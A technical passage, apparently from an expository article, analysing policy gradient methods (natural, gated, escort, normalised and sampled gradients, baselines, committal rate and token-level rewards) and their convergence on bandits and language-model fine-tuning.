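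The penalty keeps a response's probability from collapsing during training. If the better of two responses is temporarily at a disadvantage because later tokens are still bad, its odds against the other can fall by a factor of at most e^(g/β), where g is the largest disadvantage in value. This preserves the base model's abilities, but also its preference for a mediocre response.

Graded rewards make this worse because the gaps between rewards are smaller. Suppose the base model has logits of −1, 5 and 1 for three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. With a penalty of β = 0.1, training to the optimum raises the odds of the best response against the mediocre one only from e^−6 to e^−5. The best response then has a probability of about 0.7%, so further training cannot end the plateau. It can become the most likely response only if β is below 0.017.

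## Natural gradients and other changes to the update

Softmax policy gradient plateaus because its gradient contains the factor π(a), which an entropy bonus does not remove. The natural policy gradient cancels this factor. With exact gradients and a separate logit for every action, it shortens plateaus from thousands of iterations to a few dozen. Other proposed methods replace the softmax, discard the terms that reinforce a bad action, or take larger steps where the gradient is small.

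### How the factor cancels

Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of an update by how far the logits move. But near a corner, a large move in the logits may hardly change the policy. The natural gradient instead measures size by the change in the policy, using the KL divergence. For small updates, this divergence is half a quadratic form in the Fisher information matrix F, the average of g gᵀ when g is the gradient of log π(a) and a is drawn from the policy. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, write the update as

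θ ← θ + η F⁺ × gradient.

F⁺ is the pseudoinverse. F has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged.

For a bandit, F has π(a)(1 − π(a)) on the diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere. Multiplying it by any vector x gives a vector with entries π(a)(x(a) − x̄), where x̄ is the average of x under the policy. The policy gradient has entries π(a)(r(a) − r̄), so it is F times the reward vector, and F⁺ recovers the rewards up to a shared constant. Each logit therefore moves by η times its arm's advantage, again up to a shared constant, and the new policy is

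π_new(a) ∝ π(a) exp(η r(a)).

In a decision process, F has one block per state, and each block is multiplied by the visit factor d(s). The gradient contains the same factor, so d(s) cancels along with π(a|s), and the logit for action a in state s moves by ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ). The logits in a rarely visited state therefore change as fast as those in any other state with the same advantages, provided the policy visits that state at all.

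With two actions, the logit difference now grows at the constant rate Δ. The time to even odds from an initial probability p₀ is

T = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/Δ.

For Δ = 1, this is 4.6 from p₀ = 0.01, compared with 54 for the ordinary flow. From p₀ = 0.001 it is 6.9, compared with 506, and from p₀ = 10⁻⁶ it is 13.8, compared with 500,000.

The three-action trap disappears too. The best action has the largest advantage, so its logit always increases relative to the others. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the best action's logit starts 6 below that of the corner action. The gap closes at a rate of 0.1, so the two logits are equal after 60 units of time, compared with 46,500 under the ordinary flow.

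### Guarantees with exact gradients

A short argument for the flow explains why the guarantees are so much better. In a bandit, log π(a*) rises at the rate r(a*) − r̄, which is the error δ itself. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the total rise is at most log(1/π₀(a*)). The error never increases, so

δ(t) ≤ log(1/π₀(a*))/t.

The trajectory constant c has gone, and the initial probability enters only through its logarithm.

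The argument extends to decision processes if we average log π(a*|s) over states, weighting each state by how often the best policy visits it. By the performance difference lemma, this average rises at exactly the rate δ. From a uniform start with K actions per state, the error is therefore at most (log K)/t, however many states there are. The bound doesn't depend on how often the current policy visits each state, because d(s) has cancelled.

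For discrete steps, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the method reaches an error of ε within O(1/((1 − γ)²ε)) iterations if the step size is large enough. Cen and colleagues give the full bound, apart from logarithmic factors, as 2/((1 − γ)²ε) + 2/(ηε). The second term corresponds to the flow bound, and the first arises because the steps are discrete. In the earlier example with ten states and γ = 0.9, the first term is 200 iterations for an error of 1, compared with a bound of 160 billion for the ordinary gradient.

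Upper bounds alone cannot rank the two methods, but we can rank them in the worst case by using the chain of Li and colleagues to compare a lower bound for the ordinary gradient with an upper bound for the natural one. At γ = 0.96 and with large steps, the natural gradient reaches their target error of 0.07 within about 36,000 iterations, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of states.

Under the natural gradient, the chain's early states can still learn the wrong action, and they suppress the right one even faster. In the example with γ = 0.99, continuing was worth at least 0.0024 less than stopping while the later decisions were bad. If the deficit stayed at that minimum for 100 units of time, the logit of continuing would fall 24 behind, and its odds relative to stopping would drop to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. But once the later decisions are right, continuing is worth 0.42 more than stopping,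 and the natural gradient flow makes up the 24 logits in 0.6 units of time. The ordinary gradient would still multiply that advantage by the tiny probability of continuing.

### Adding entropy

With an entropy bonus at temperature τ, the natural update in a bandit becomes

π_new(a) ∝ π(a)^(1 − ητ) exp(η r(a)).

Cen and colleagues prove that the largest error in any log-probability shrinks in proportion to (1 − ητ)^t, a rate that does not depend on the action probabilities. With τ = 0.02 and a step size η of 0.4, each tenfold cut in the error takes about 290 iterations, whereas the guarantee for the ordinary regularised gradient was 5 × 10²¹ iterations. With η = 1/τ, the method reaches the regularised optimum in a single iteration.

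Their theorem for decision processes gives the same factor, 1 − ητ, for every step size up to (1 − γ)/τ. At the largest step size, the error in the action values is multiplied by γ at each iteration. Close to the optimum, convergence is quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each iteration.

Here too, the linear convergence is to a biased policy. To get within ε of the best unregularised value, Cen and colleagues set τ = (1 − γ)ε/(4 log K). With a fixed step size, the number of iterations is again proportional to 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. It stays logarithmic in 1/ε only if the step size grows as τ shrinks. For γ = 0.9, three actions and ε = 0.1, the largest step size is 44, which makes the method close to policy iteration, where the policy switches immediately to the action with the highest current value.

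The entropy bonus therefore matters less here than it does for the ordinary gradient. In a bandit, the unregularised natural flow already converges linearly, with an error that eventually falls like exp(−Δt). The bonus can still shorten a plateau. For example, with Δ = τ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 0.001 for the best action, it shortens the plateau from 69 units of time to 21.

### What survives in a neural network

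A model with a billion parameters would have a Fisher matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, so practitioners can only approximate its inverse. Shared parameters also turn the exact natural gradient into a least-squares fit. It becomes the parameter change whose effect on the log-probabilities best matches the advantages, with each state and action weighted by how often the current policy produces them. An action with probability 0.001 therefore has almost no weight. If the parameters cannot match every advantage, the natural gradient may fit the common actions and get the rare ones wrong, including the one that would end a plateau.

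*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a linear rate when the logits are linear in a set of features, so the theorem does not cover neural networks. The rate holds only up to an error that depends on how well the features fit, and it requires conditions on the features and on how well the policy covers the relevant states.

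Two widely used algorithms are based on this method. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. It approximates the natural gradient direction without storing F, then searches along that direction for a step that respects the limit. According to Cen and colleagues, TRPO with a tabular policy amounts to the regularised natural update with a line search.

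The limit on the divergence also lengthens the steps near a corner. With exact gradients, two actions and a typical limit of 0.01, a single update can raise the better action's probability from 0.001 to 0.0135. When Δ = 1, the ordinary flow needs more than 460 units of time to make the same change.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and which many developers use to fine-tune language models, is further from the theory and uses no Fisher matrix. It takes several gradient steps on each batch and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. No action has reached this limit at the start of a batch, so the first gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, with the factor π(a) intact. Because the limit is proportional, it is also tight for rare actions in absolute terms. With a 20% limit, an action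 that moved exactly to the limit in every batch would take about 34 batches to go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, and plain gradient steps on a table of logits would usually move it much less per batch.

Li and colleagues suggest that their lower bound helps explain why TRPO and PPO work better in practice. The success of these algorithms is weak evidence for that explanation. Both also reuse data and limit the damage from a bad batch, which would help even on problems without plateaus. PPO resembles the natural gradient less than TRPO does but is more popular. The natural gradient's theoretical benefit comes from actions that the policy almost never takes, and a real training run would have to estimate the advantages of those actions from almost no samples.

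### The escort transform

Mei and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient and replace the softmax. Their escort transform gives action a the probability

π(a) = |θ(a)|^p / Σ |θ(b)|^p,

where p is an exponent of at least 1, not a probability. The gradient then contains π(a)^(1 − 1/p) in place of π(a). For p = 2 this is the square root of π(a), for p = 1 the factor disappears, and as p grows it approaches the softmax factor.

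With a step size proportional to the squared length of the parameter vector, the error in a bandit with K arms is at most

9K^(1/p) / (c^(2 − 2/p) t)

for p = 1 and for every p from 2 upwards. The bound for the softmax was 5/(c²t). With ten arms and c = 0.001, the numerators over t are 5 million for the softmax, about 28,000 for p = 2 and 90 for p = 1. But the factor K^(1/p) makes small exponents costly when there are many actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the numerator for p = 1 is 900,000.

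When p = 2, π(a) is θ(a)² divided by the squared length of θ. If the step size is a quarter of that squared length, as in the paper's flow result, each θ(a) changes at the rate ½θ(a)A(a), so log π(a) changes at the rate A(a), exactly as it does under the natural gradient flow. This explains why Mei and colleagues found that p = 2 performed much like a multiplicative update in a simulation with three arms.

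For decision processes, the bound with p = 1 is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and contains no constant that depends on the training trajectory, provided that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state in training. However, the transform is not differentiable at zero for p = 1, and the paper reports better-behaved curves for p ≥ 2.

Simply adding this transform to a pretrained language model would not help. To reproduce the model's current probabilities, one would set θ(a) = exp(z(a)/p), where z(a) is the model's logit. The transform then maps the logits to the same probabilities as the softmax, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the logits is also the same. To benefit from the transform, the network would have to learn to output θ directly.

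### Gating out the harmful terms

Mei and Osband keep the softmax and reduce the influence of the harmful actions that cause the trap. The proposed method, delightful policy gradient, multiplies action a's contribution by the gate

w(a) = σ(A(a) × (−log π(a)) / λ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and λ is a temperature. The action's surprisal, −log π(a), is large for rare actions. Rare actions get a weight close to 1 if their advantage is positive and close to 0 if it is negative. As λ goes to zero, the gate discards every term with a negative advantage.

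Because the gate depends on surprisal as well as the advantage, it leaves a harmful action with a share of its influence that falls like a power of the action's probability. If the gate depended on the advantage alone, that share would stay fixed however rare the action became, and the argument would fail.

In the three-action example, with 1.8% of the probability on the worst action, the ordinary gradient makes the best action fall further behind the corner action unless the best action's probability is at least about 0.07. In the limit of zero temperature, this threshold drops to about 0.0014, which is below the best action's starting probability of 0.0024. Integrating the flow by hand gives an escape time of about 2,900 units instead of 46,500. At λ = 1, the setting in the paper's experiments, the best action still falls further behind at first, but about 65 times more slowly than under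 the ordinary gradient.

Gating does not remove the other cause of slowness, the best action's small probability. With two actions, the logit difference grows at 2Δp(1 − p)² under the zero-temperature gate, where p is again the better action's probability. The ordinary rate is 2Δp(1 − p), so gating is slightly slower. The gated rate also fits the near-linear growth of the escape time with 1/Δ in the paper's simulations, since the quadratic growth came from the third action.

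The paper's escape theorem sounds stronger than it is. It concerns the zero-temperature limit near the corner of an action j and bounds the time until the best action draws level or the policy leaves a certain region. With ε₀ = 1 − π₀(j), the bound is

(4K/(Δε₀)) log(π₀(j)/π₀(a*)),

where Δ is now the difference in reward between the best action and action j. Mei and Osband describe it as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio. But it also contains 1/ε₀, which grows without limit as the policy approaches the corner. Its sector condition requires the best action to have at least a share 1/K of the probability that is not on j. Within the sector, the bound is always larger than 4/(Δπ₀(a*)) once the logarithm exceeds 1, so it never improves on the ordinary two-action escape time of about 1/(2Δπ₀(a*)). Neither of the starting policies in the paper's bandit experiments meets the sector condition.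 Gating helped in those runs anyway, so the condition is sufficient but evidently not necessary.

The convergence proofs include the incorrect claim that, near a corner, the set of policies where the best action loses probability has measure zero. The condition derived for this set is an inequality, roughly that π(a*) is below a constant times the squared probabilities of the other actions, so the set has positive volume, although its share of the space vanishes close to the corner. The proofs also switch to an update that adds the gated advantage directly to the logit, without the factor π(a). Convergence is easy to show for that update in a bandit, because the best action's logit always gains at least as much as any other, but this doesn't prove convergence for the gated gradient used in the experiments.

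Shared parameters can make gating converge to a suboptimal policy. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, an episode visits one of two states with equal probability, and a single parameter sets the probability p of a risky action in both. The risky action earns 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, and the safe action earns 0. Expected reward is −45p, so the optimal p is zero, and the ordinary gradient converges to that value. The zero-temperature gate keeps the positive term from the first state but discards the large negative term from the second, so training settles at p = 1/11, with an expected reward of about −4.1. At λ = 1 it settles at a slightly worse value, near p = 0.116.

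A language model could face the same conflict if one habit helped on many prompts and did serious harm on others. The counterexample doesn't show how often this happens, and gating did outperform the ordinary gradient in an image-classification test with a shared network.

### Longer steps and normalised gradients

Neither taking larger steps nor normalising the gradient overcame the tiny gradients on plateaus in the bandit tests of Mei and colleagues. A large fixed step can make a plateau far longer. In the slow run described earlier, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy started with 1% on the best arm, 5% on the middle arm and 94% on the worst. A first step of size 1,000 raises the middle arm's logit by 37.6 and the best arm's by only 8.5, so the best arm's probability falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Recovery then takes around 100 billion iterations, even at that step size, whereas the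 original run took fewer than 8,000 at a step size of 0.4.

A useful rule has to take long steps only where they are safe. *Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization* (Mei, Gao and colleagues, 2021) derives such a rule from a finer estimate of curvature. The earlier convergence proof used a fixed limit of 5/2 on the curvature, but this paper shows that the curvature at any policy is at most three times the length of the gradient there. Where the gradient is small, the surface therefore curves little, and a long step cannot overshoot by much.

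Their update divides the gradient by its length, so every step moves the logits by the same distance, η = 1/6. The curvature bound then guarantees that expected reward rises by at least one twelfth of the gradient's length. The ordinary update guarantees only a fifth of the squared length, which is far less on a plateau. Since the gradient is at least cδ long, the error satisfies

δ(t) ≤ exp(−c(t − 1)/12) δ(1).

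This is linear convergence to the true optimum, without an entropy bonus, and c appears where the ordinary bound has c².

The same calculation guarantees improvement only when η is below 2/9, so normalising with an arbitrary step length may not improve the policy. This is one way the earlier negative finding and the later theorem can both be right. Normalising also doesn't change the gradient's direction, so the policy still moves towards the suboptimal corner but passes through its neighbourhood faster.

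The next table compares the methods' calculated performance on the two standard cases. It shows approximately how many iterations each method takes until the best action ties for most probable. The step size is 1/6 for the normalised gradient and 0.4 for the other methods.

| Method | Two actions, Δ = 1, initial probability 0.001 | Three-action trap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1,270 | 116,000 |
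| Gated gradient, zero temperature | 1,280 | 7,200 |
| Natural gradient | 18 | 150 |
| Normalised gradient | 30 | 65 |

The normalised gradient does well in the trap because its iteration count depends on the distance the logits travel, which is only about 10 in this example. Crossing an ordinary plateau takes a long time, but the logits move only a short distance. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than these counts because it still depends on c, which is about 0.00024 in the trap.

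For decision processes, Mei and colleagues prove linear convergence under the usual assumption that training starts in every state with positive probability. In the earlier example with ten states, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1 after about 11 million iterations instead of 160 billion. They leave open whether c can be extremely small for their method.

The chain of Li and colleagues suggests that short normalised steps would still need a number of iterations that grows exponentially with the effective horizon. In the limit of short steps, the normalised method follows the same path through the space of logits as the ordinary gradient, at a different speed, so it has the same trajectory constant. The distance along that path grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the ordinary gradient's training time. That time is doubly exponential in the effective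 horizon, so its logarithm is still exponential. The natural gradient avoids this because it changes the direction of the update as well as its length.

Both remedies need an accurate gradient where the gradient is smallest. When the gradient is estimated from samples, dividing it by a small length or a small probability magnifies the noise as well as the signal.

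## What changes when gradients are sampled

A learner that doesn't know the mean rewards can't compute the exact gradient, so it has to draw actions from its own policy and estimate the gradient from the rewards it observes. In bandits, the ordinary softmax gradient still converges to the best policy with these estimates. The natural and normalised gradients, which left plateaus fastest when gradients were exact, can settle permanently on a worse action.

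### The sampled update

At each step, the learner draws one action a from the policy and observes a reward R. It raises the logit of a by η(1 − π(a))R and lowers the logit of every other action b by ηπ(b)R. The gradient estimate is unbiased because the expected change in the logit of any action a is ηπ(a)(r(a) − r̄), the same as the true gradient step.

Single sampled steps differ greatly from this average. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the better one has probability 0.001. An exact gradient step raises the better action's logit by 0.0001η. A sampled step lowers that logit by 0.0009η when the worse action is drawn, which happens 999 times in 1,000 on average. Only a draw of the better action raises it, by 0.999η.

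An action with probability p appears once in 1/p draws on average. If p stays fixed and small, the action has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1/p draws and a 5% chance of not appearing in the first 3/p. If rewards are positive, the learner keeps reinforcing the other actions until this one appears, so p falls and the expected wait grows.

### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* compares methods by their committal rate, which measures how fast the policy would become certain of an action a if the learner drew a at every step. The rate is the largest power α for which 1 − π(a) falls like 1/t^α, and it is infinite if the fall is exponential.

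Convergence with probability 1 requires every suboptimal action to have a committal rate of at most 1. The chance of drawing an action a at every step is the product of the probabilities π(a) at each step, which stays above zero only if the sum of 1 − π(a) over all steps is finite. The sum of 1/t^α is infinite for α = 1 but finite for any α above 1. If a suboptimal action has a committal rate above 1, the learner may therefore keep drawing only that action forever.

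The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its update contains the factor 1 − π(a), so each further draw of a favoured action raises its logit by less. With two actions, 1 − π(a) falls to about 1/(2ηRt) after t consecutive draws, and the probability of an unbroken run of n draws falls roughly like n^(−1/(2ηR)). That probability goes to zero, but very slowly if the learning rate η is large.

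The natural gradient raises the logit of the drawn action by ηR/π(a). Near a corner, π(a) is close to 1, so each draw adds about ηR. The logit then grows linearly and 1 − π(a) shrinks exponentially. The normalised gradient moves the logits by a fixed distance at each step, so 1 − π(a) again shrinks exponentially. Both methods have an infinite committal rate, and the paper proves that under either one the policy has a positive probability of converging to any given action. Wesley Chung and colleagues had earlier shown this for the natural gradient with two actions.

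### A run that never finds the better action

This example again uses rewards of 1 and 0.9, observed without noise, but each action starts with probability 0.5 and the step size is 0.4. If the learner draws the worse action first, the natural gradient raises that action's logit by 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72, and the better action's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The table shows runs in which the learner keeps drawing the worse action.

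| Draws of the worse action in a row | Natural: chance of this run | Natural: better action's probability afterwards | Ordinary: chance of this run | Ordinary: better action's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0014 | 0.014 |

Under the natural gradient, the probability that the learner has not yet tried the better action levels off at about 0.16, so in roughly one run in six it never tries that action. Under the ordinary gradient, this probability keeps falling towards zero.

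The total risk of ending on the worse action is higher than 0.16, because a run can also settle on that action after the learner has tried both. When the worse action has a probability of 0.01, one draw raises its logit by 36 and its probability to almost 1. If the two rewards were equal, half the runs would end on each action by symmetry. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, the risk is probably a little below half.

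### Speed against certainty

The paper also proves that a method generally can't both approach the best policy faster than 1/t and converge to it with probability 1. The first requires a committal rate above 1 for the best action, and the second requires a committal rate of at most 1 for every other action. A method with the same committal rate for the best action and some worse one can therefore achieve at most one of the two. The theorem also assumes that repeatedly drawing the best action leaves its probability at least as high as any other sequence of draws would.

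These results assume positive rewards observed without noise, so the difficulty comes entirely from not seeing the rewards of actions the learner didn't draw. A low committal rate doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best action, because an update that never changes the policy has a committal rate of zero.

Outside information can remove the conflict between speed and certainty. If the learner subtracts a number between the best and second-best rewards from every observed reward, drawing the best action raises its logit and drawing a worse action lowers that action's logit. The natural gradient then converges to the best action both quickly and with certainty. But the learner would need to know almost everything it is trying to find out in order to choose such a number.

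Running the method several times is more practical. If each run fails independently with probability one half, the chance that all seven of seven runs fail is below 1%, and the learner can keep the best result. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* suggests that this trade-off explains why TRPO and PPO are sensitive to the random seed. The support for this explanation is limited, because the paper classes both algorithms as natural-gradient methods without calculating a committal rate for either. Both also normally subtract a baseline, which can change the committal rate completely.

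### What a baseline does

A baseline is a number that the learner subtracts from each reward before updating. If it doesn't depend on the drawn action, the expected update stays the same. Baselines are usually used to reduce variance, but *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this doesn't explain why they help the natural gradient. Subtracting the policy's true mean reward r̄ restores convergence with probability 1, even though the natural gradient's variance grows without limit near a corner with or without a baseline.

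The baseline works by lowering the committal rate. When the policy almost always picks action a, r̄ is close to r(a), so drawing a again barely changes its logit. The logit therefore grows at most logarithmically, and 1 − π(a) falls no faster than 1/t. With two actions and noiseless rewards, the worse action's reward is always below r̄, so drawing that action always makes it less likely.

For noisy but bounded rewards, the paper proves that the expected error is at most a constant times 1/t. The theorem uses a learning rate proportional to π(a)|r(a) − r̄| for the drawn action a. The factor π(a) cancels the division by π(a) that defines the natural gradient, so an action's expected logit change is proportional to its own probability, as under the ordinary gradient. This restores guaranteed convergence but removes the property that made the natural gradient fast. The bound also contains the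 trajectory constant c, now as an average of c² over runs.

The paper simulates a problem with 20 actions, where the best two have mean rewards of about 0.97 and 0.95 and the policy starts with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best. Individual rewards are about 3 above or below their means. The policy stays near the second-best action for about eight million iterations before it leaves. Even this result relies on the true values of r̄ and r(a), which a real learner would have to estimate.

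### What the proofs guarantee for the ordinary gradient

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong et al., 2023) proves that the ordinary sampled gradient converges with probability 1 at a constant learning rate, assuming bounded rewards and no ties between mean rewards. Standard theory calls for a learning rate that shrinks over time, because otherwise the noise eventually exceeds the progress. Here the noise fades by itself because, near a corner, the learner nearly always draws the favoured action, and the factor 1 − π(a) makes those updates tiny. The expected squared length of the sampled gradient is at most a constant times the length of the exact gradient.

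The theorem sets the learning rate to Δ²/(40K^(3/2)R³), where R bounds the size of the rewards and Δ is here the smallest difference between any two mean rewards. It states that the expected error is at most

80K^(3/2)R³ / (Δ² E[c²] t),

where E[c²] is the average of c² over runs. For four arms with Δ = 0.15, R = 1 and a uniform start, the learning rate is about 0.00007 and the bound is at least 455,000/t. The bound with exact gradients was 80/t.

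The convergence rate is less certain than convergence itself. Runs with a small c have the largest errors, but the average of c² mostly reflects runs with a large c. Bounding each run separately would give an average of 1/c², which could be far larger. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, report a potential problem with the result and propose a fix only for two arms.

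Sampling doesn't remove plateaus. Mei and colleagues show that the earlier lower bound on the time to leave a plateau carries over to sampled gradients. In their simulations with ten arms, runs that started with a probability of 0.02 or 0.03 on the best arm showed long plateaus. Subtracting the average past reward as a baseline made these runs slower, which Mei and colleagues attribute to a smaller rise in the best arm's logit when the learner draws it. A baseline doesn't change the expected update, so the difference must come from the fluctuations around that expectation.

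*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the limit on the learning rate. For bounded rewards without ties, the ordinary sampled gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof first shows that the learner draws at least two arms infinitely often. If it eventually drew only one arm, all logits would stay bounded, so every arm's probability would stay above some positive constant and the learner would draw the others again.

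Suppose next that the learner draws the best arm only finitely often. The best arm's logit then stays bounded. Of the arms that the learner draws infinitely often, the one with the lowest reward eventually has a reward below r̄, so its logit can't grow without limit. The ratio of its probability to the best arm's is therefore bounded. This is a contradiction, because an arm that the learner draws infinitely often must at times become arbitrarily more likely than one it draws only finitely often.

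This theorem gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes, because its only rate, an average error that falls like log(T)/T, holds only after some unspecified time. In the paper's simulations, four arms had mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and each run lasted a million steps. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged. At 100, one of the ten runs was still stuck near a wrong arm at the end, and at 1,000, three were.

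The paper leaves open why large learning rates prolong plateaus, but the update rule suggests an explanation. At a learning rate of 1,000, a single draw of the second arm with a reward of 0.05 gives it a logit lead of 50. The other arms then have a combined probability of about 10⁻²¹, so the learner won't draw them again in any realistic time. If every draw has this effect, about 40% of runs should get stuck, which is consistent with three in ten getting stuck.

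### How small the learning rate must be

A learner can eventually converge and still lose a lot of reward on the way. Bandit theory measures this loss by the regret, the total shortfall against always choosing the best arm. Over T steps, regret that grows like log T is close to the best possible, whereas regret proportional to T means the learner is still losing a fixed amount per step on average.

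For two arms with rewards between −1 and 1 and a uniform initial policy, Baudry and colleagues find a threshold for the learning rate η close to the reward gap Δ. If η is slightly below Δ, the regret after T steps is at most about log(T)/(2η) plus a constant. For Δ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 20,000 steps, their full bound is about 81, while choosing at random would give a regret of 1,000. Above the threshold, the regret on some bandits grows at least like T^(1−Δ/η), up to logarithmic factors.

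In a hard two-armed case, the better arm gives a random reward of 1 or −1 with mean Δ, and the other always gives 0. A few early losses can push the better arm's probability so low that the learner is unlikely to draw it again before the run ends. In 10,000 simulated runs of 20,000 steps with Δ = 0.1, the share that did worse than random choice rose with the learning rate η, from 0.06% at η = Δ/2 to 0.5% at Δ, 3.6% at 2Δ and 15.5% at 5Δ. These failed runs would eventually recover, but they account for most of the average loss. A learner that doesn't know Δ can set η to √(log T/T), which limits the regret to the order of √(T log T) for two arms.

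Baudry and colleagues prove that, with K arms, η must shrink at least in proportion to 1/K to guarantee logarithmic regret, and they conjecture a threshold near 2Δ/K.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time model with a uniform start and Gaussian reward noise. If the noise has variance 1, each logit follows

dθ(a) = ηπ(a)(r(a) − r̄) dt + noise of variance η²π(a)(1 − π(a)) dt.

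Without the noise, the model is the gradient flow run at speed η. Since the systematic part is proportional to η and the noise variance to η², a smaller learning rate makes the path follow the flow more closely. Lattimore believes the model approximates the discrete algorithm well but does not prove it.

With two arms, the model agrees with the discrete result, and a learning rate slightly below Δ gives near-optimal regret. For K arms and a run of length n, the theorem requires η ≤ Δ²/(8 log(2n²)) and bounds the regret by a constant times K log(K) log(n)/η. With Δ = 0.1 and n = 20,000, the largest learning rate allowed is about 0.00006, compared with nearly 0.1 for two arms. If all worse arms have the same reward, a learning rate of order Δ/log n is small enough.

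The dependence on Δ² comes at least partly from the algorithm rather than the proof. Lattimore constructs a bandit in which the second-best arm trails the best by Δ and all the others trail it by 1. As the bad arms lose probability, the best two gain it, and whichever of the two has more probability gains faster. The true difference between them contributes about 2Δ to the early lead and noise contributes about √η. Both contributions are then amplified equally, so noise largely determines which arm wins once η is well above Δ². For Δ = 0.1, this approximation gives the wrong arm roughly a 30% chance of winning at η = 0.1, a few percent at 0.01 and almost none at 0.001.

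Once the policy concentrates on the wrong arm, the best arm's probability can fall below 1/n, and the regret is then proportional to n. The theorem requires the number of arms to grow like log(n/Δ), so for a fixed number of arms it covers only runs up to a certain length. Simulations of the discrete algorithm with Δ = 0.002 showed the same behaviour, but it seemed to disappear with three arms.

In this construction, noise alone can trap a policy that starts out uniform. With exact gradients, this kind of trap occurred only when the initial policy was bad.

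### How sampling changes the ranking

The next table compares what theory guarantees for bandits with exact gradients and with one sampled action per step.

| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Error of order 1/t, long plateaus | Converges with probability 1, long plateaus |
| Natural gradient | Linear convergence, short plateaus | Can settle on a worse action |
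| Natural gradient with true-value baseline | Same as without the baseline | Converges with probability 1 at order 1/t, long plateaus |
| Normalised gradient | Linear convergence | Can settle on a worse action |
| Entropy regularisation | Linear convergence to a biased policy | Order 1/√t with a decaying learning rate |

The last entry comes from a survey of earlier results by Mei and colleagues. It is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that entropy regularisation is slower than the ordinary gradient when both use samples.

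Larger batches bring the sampled natural gradient closer to the exact one, but a plateau requires many samples per batch. If the better action has a probability of 0.001, a batch needs about 3,000 draws to include it 95% of the time. In the earlier example with Δ = 1, the exact ordinary gradient crossed the plateau in 1,270 iterations. If the sampled ordinary gradient followed its average path at one draw per step, it would cross the plateau in fewer draws than the natural gradient needs for one such batch.

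Language-model fine-tuning usually samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If all the responses in a group are identical and the reward is deterministic, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Drawing the same response repeatedly therefore doesn't increase its probability, so the failure of the natural gradient without a baseline doesn't carry over directly. The model still has to sample a rare correct response before it can learn from it, and groups in which every response fails provide no signal.

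## What theory predicts for token-level policies

The bandit results treat a language model's complete response as one action, but the model generates it token by token, and one wrong token can make the whole response wrong. If only a correct complete response is rewarded, learning time can grow exponentially with the response's length. Rewarding individual tokens can remove this exponential growth. Normalising rewards, as many developers do, shortens learning time, but it still grows exponentially.

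### One correct response of N tokens

Suppose the policy has two choices for each token, and one sequence of N tokens earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. Every prefix has its own pair of logits. Along the rewarded sequence, the policy picks the correct token with probability q at every position.

The gradient for a token's logit is the probability of the prefix, times the token's probability, times its advantage. At position i, the prefix has probability q^(i−1). The right token leads to the reward with probability q^(N−i) and the wrong one never does, so the right token's advantage is (1 − q)q^(N−i). The product is

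q^(i−1) × q × (1 − q)q^(N−i) = q^N (1 − q).

The position i drops out, so all positions learn at the same speed and continue to share the same q. The wrong token's logit falls as fast as the right token's rises, so their difference grows at 2q^N(1 − q). As in the two-action bandit, a change in this difference changes q by a further factor of q(1 − q), which gives

dq/dt = 2q^(N+1) (1 − q)².

Each token's gradient contains the factor q^N because a token is rewarded only if all the others are also correct. Starting from q = 0.5, the complete response takes about 290 units of time to reach a probability of one half for N = 10, and about 118,000 for N = 20. For long responses the time is close to 2^(N+1)/N, so each additional token nearly doubles it.

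The token-level policy is still somewhat faster than a bandit that chooses between two complete responses. If the bandit starts with the same probability of success as the 20-token policy, about one in a million, it needs about 524,000 units. The token-level policy's success probability initially grows five times as fast because the policy improves 20 choices at once.

If the policy starts with greater accuracy on each token, the problem appears at longer response lengths. At 90% accuracy per token, a response of 100 tokens still takes about 24,000 units.

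### Rewarding each correct token

An outcome reward depends only on the finished response. A process reward also gives feedback along the way. Suppose each token earns 1 if it and all earlier tokens are right, and the update for each token uses only that token's own reward. The logit difference at position i then grows at

2 × (probability of the correct prefix) × q(i) (1 − q(i)),

where q(i) is the probability of the right token there. Later tokens no longer matter. The first token learns as if it were a two-action bandit starting from even odds, and the second follows as soon as the first is usually right.

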